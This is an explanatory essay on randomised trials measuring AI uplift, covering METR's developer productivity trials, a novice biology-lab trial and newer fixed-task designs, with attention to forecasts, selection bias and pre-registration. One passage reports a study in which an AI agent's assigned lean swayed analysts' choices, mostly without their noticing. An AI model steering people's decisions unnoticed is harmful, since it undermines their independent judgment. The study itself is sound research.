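METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial from February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and completed 246 of them, at about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin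 flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Before each task was assigned, its developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts.

| Source | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
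|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The paper mentions no registered analysis plan, so the trial was not pre-registered. The experts made their forecasts while the trial was under way, before the researchers knew the final result, but nobody had agreed what result would count against which claim.

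The missing plan matters because the analysis involved choices. On average, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But by chance the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, with developers expecting them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. The estimated change in time is e^β − 1, which gives the 19%. The adjustment is sensible and uses only forecasts made before the coin flip, but readers can't check that the researchers chose it before seeing the results. Other reasonable choices gave similar answers. Leaving out 25 early tasks that the researchers had randomised by a different method gave a slowdown of 20%, and extreme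 assumptions about missing review times gave 14% and 23%.

The trial gives much stronger evidence that the developers' forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed them down. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the result is about 2.2 standard errors from zero but more than five from the developers' forecast, so no plausible change to the analysis would reconcile the result with the forecast. For this reason, METR (2025) considered presenting the trial mainly as evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It still put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident that the effect was real in this trial.

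The interval also treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 developers did them. That is reasonable for the average effect on these developers, but another 16 might respond to AI differently, and the interval does not account for that.

### What the failed forecasts refute

The forecasts that failed were about particular tools used by people who knew their projects extremely well. The wider claim that AI speeds up programming implies such a forecast only if we also assume, for example, that AI helps an expert on familiar code as much as a newcomer on a small project. Two earlier trials had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that better models would fail in the same setting.

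They also examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and repairing its work. The projects were large and old, and much of the knowledge needed to change them was in the developers' heads. The developers knew the code well, which left less for AI to add, and their optimism may have led them to use AI when it didn't help. This evidence comes from interviews, recordings and comparisons within small groups of tasks, so the five explanations are hypotheses to test in a new trial. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, a result that mattered for the next trial.

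### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would be clear evidence of a speed-up even if the trial had run without problems.

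*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes several problems with METR's trial. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

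The interval can't account for this. Suppose developers have 1,000 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on 400 of them and makes no difference to the other 600, so it saves 20% overall. If the developers hold back 300 of the 400 from the trial, AI saves only 7% on the remaining 700 tasks. A trial ten times as large would have an interval about a third as wide, but the interval would close in on 7%. This error is called selection bias. It comes from how tasks or people are selected for the study, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce it.

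The coin flip still makes a fair comparison on the tasks that developers submit, so 7% would be a correct estimate for those tasks. Dropping tasks after the coin flip is a more serious problem, because the two sets of tasks are then no longer comparable. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial, developers left unfinished seven tasks that didn't allow AI and six that did. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their tasks.

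METR concluded that AI probably saved developers more time than the estimates suggest. This is the most likely direction of bias, because the missing people and tasks are those with the most to gain from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside re-analysis, supports this conclusion. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The true saving could still be smaller than estimated. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

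The swing for returning developers, from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second, is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce. Better tools and a change in which tasks the developers submitted are both likely causes, and the trial can't separate the two.

Each of METR's proposed remedies has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI, but they are more expensive. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but it would discourage even more developers from taking part and reduce the study's power. Giving everyone the same fixed task removes the choice of tasks but also much of the realism that set the first trial apart.

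### Evidence from outside trials

Surveys are cheaper than randomised trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The gap may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

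These answers suffer from selection bias too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. They also rely on self-assessment, which was wrong in the first trial, where developers who had taken 19% longer believed they had saved 20%. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A trial that times one developer on one task would miss much of this extra work, because it falls on colleagues. However, the firms were not randomly assigned, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths.

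### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge, raising the concern that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

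The main outcome was completing three laboratory tasks that together model the core of a virology workflow. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it, so they don't prove that the models were harmless. If a doubling is the smallest effect that would matter for safety, the result is inconclusive, because the upper end of the interval is not below 2. The trial is evidence against AI multiplying the success rate by much more than 2.6 for beginners using mid-2025 models.

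The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given about 90% power with 75 people per group. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the success rate, for a significant result at the one-sided 5% level. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group by the usual sample-size formula.

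### Ratios, percentage points and forecasts

Hong and colleagues also report forecasts from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Whether the forecasts failed depends on the scale.

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 21.6 |
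| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 | 15.0 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (about −10 to 7) |

The data rule out both the planning assumption and the forecast in percentage points, since gains of 15 or 22 points lie far outside the interval, but they don't rule out either as a ratio. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many beginners would succeed with AI, but may have been right that AI doubles their chances. A falsification condition for a rare outcome therefore has to specify whether it uses percentage points or a ratio. A policymaker can use the difference in points to see how many more people out of 100 would succeed, and the ratio to see how much AI multiplies a risk that may start out very small.

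Forecasters expected too much from AI in both METR's first trial and this one, but two trials are too few to show that they generally do. The forecasters also made different mistakes, as METR's got the direction of the effect wrong, whereas the biology forecasters mainly underestimated how hard the tasks were for anyone.

### Two registrations and a later estimate

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began any activities, so the main outcome was fixed before there were any data. They registered the detailed statistical plan after data collection had begun but before unblinding, the point at which the analysts learn who was in which group, so they couldn't tell which choices would favour AI. As in SPECFORM, they assigned participants to groups using values from NIST's public random-number service.

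Blinding also makes a late change easier to accept. After the sessions ended but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the success threshold for one of the three core tasks because the materials they had supplied made the original too hard to reach. The change could affect how many people succeeded, but nobody could have chosen it to favour one group.

The estimate that AI multiplies success by about 1.4 is exploratory and doesn't replace the registered result. Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model behind it after the trial, when they had seen how few people had finished. The model pooled results from five tasks, including one before the core sequence and one after it, to estimate the effect on a "typical" task. The estimate was 1.42, with an 86% probability that AI helps and a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). Pooling makes good use of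 scarce data, and other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

Other findings also suggest a modest benefit. On cell culture, one of the individual tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The second comparison is less secure than its p-value suggests, because it leaves out 25 people whose attendance may have depended on how their work was going. A later analysis divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

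### What tests of models alone leave out

A model can answer expert questions correctly in a test, but its answers help a beginner only if the beginner asks a useful question, notices when the answer is wrong, and carries out the work by hand. Hong and colleagues found problems with each of these steps. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate physical skills better than text does. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

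Trials can also reveal influence that participants don't notice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 data analysts to study a policy question with an AI agent. Several of the decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for each time. On the analytical decisions, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any answer when they explained their choices. Testing the agent alone could not have measured this influence, because every option it recommended was reasonable.

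This trial registered four effects. Two were large and clear. The agent's lean shifted people's choice of analytical options by 72 percentage points and made them much more likely to switch sides. The effect on the final policy recommendation remains uncertain, because the other two estimates, 17 and 23 points, were not statistically significant.

Benchmarks keep the advantage of speed, since a trial takes months and researchers have to recruit people again for each new model.

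### How fast the results age

Developers completed most of the tasks in METR's first trial in February and March 2025. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025. The biology trial started to become outdated before it ended, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two weeks before the last session. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after that session, and they warn against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Later models may give better answers, and beginners may have become better at using AI.

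In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators have turned to evidence that is quicker to collect but that outsiders can't always check. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

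A newer trial design keeps random assignment but gives every participant an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

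Both models are newer than any in the two 2025 trials, so the large gap between them suggests that a trial's figures can go out of date quickly, at least on this one task. Researchers could repeat the design with each new model, and participants would have no reason to drop out to avoid working by hand. But the design has no comparison group without AI, so the pilot can show that one model helps more than another, but not how much either helps.
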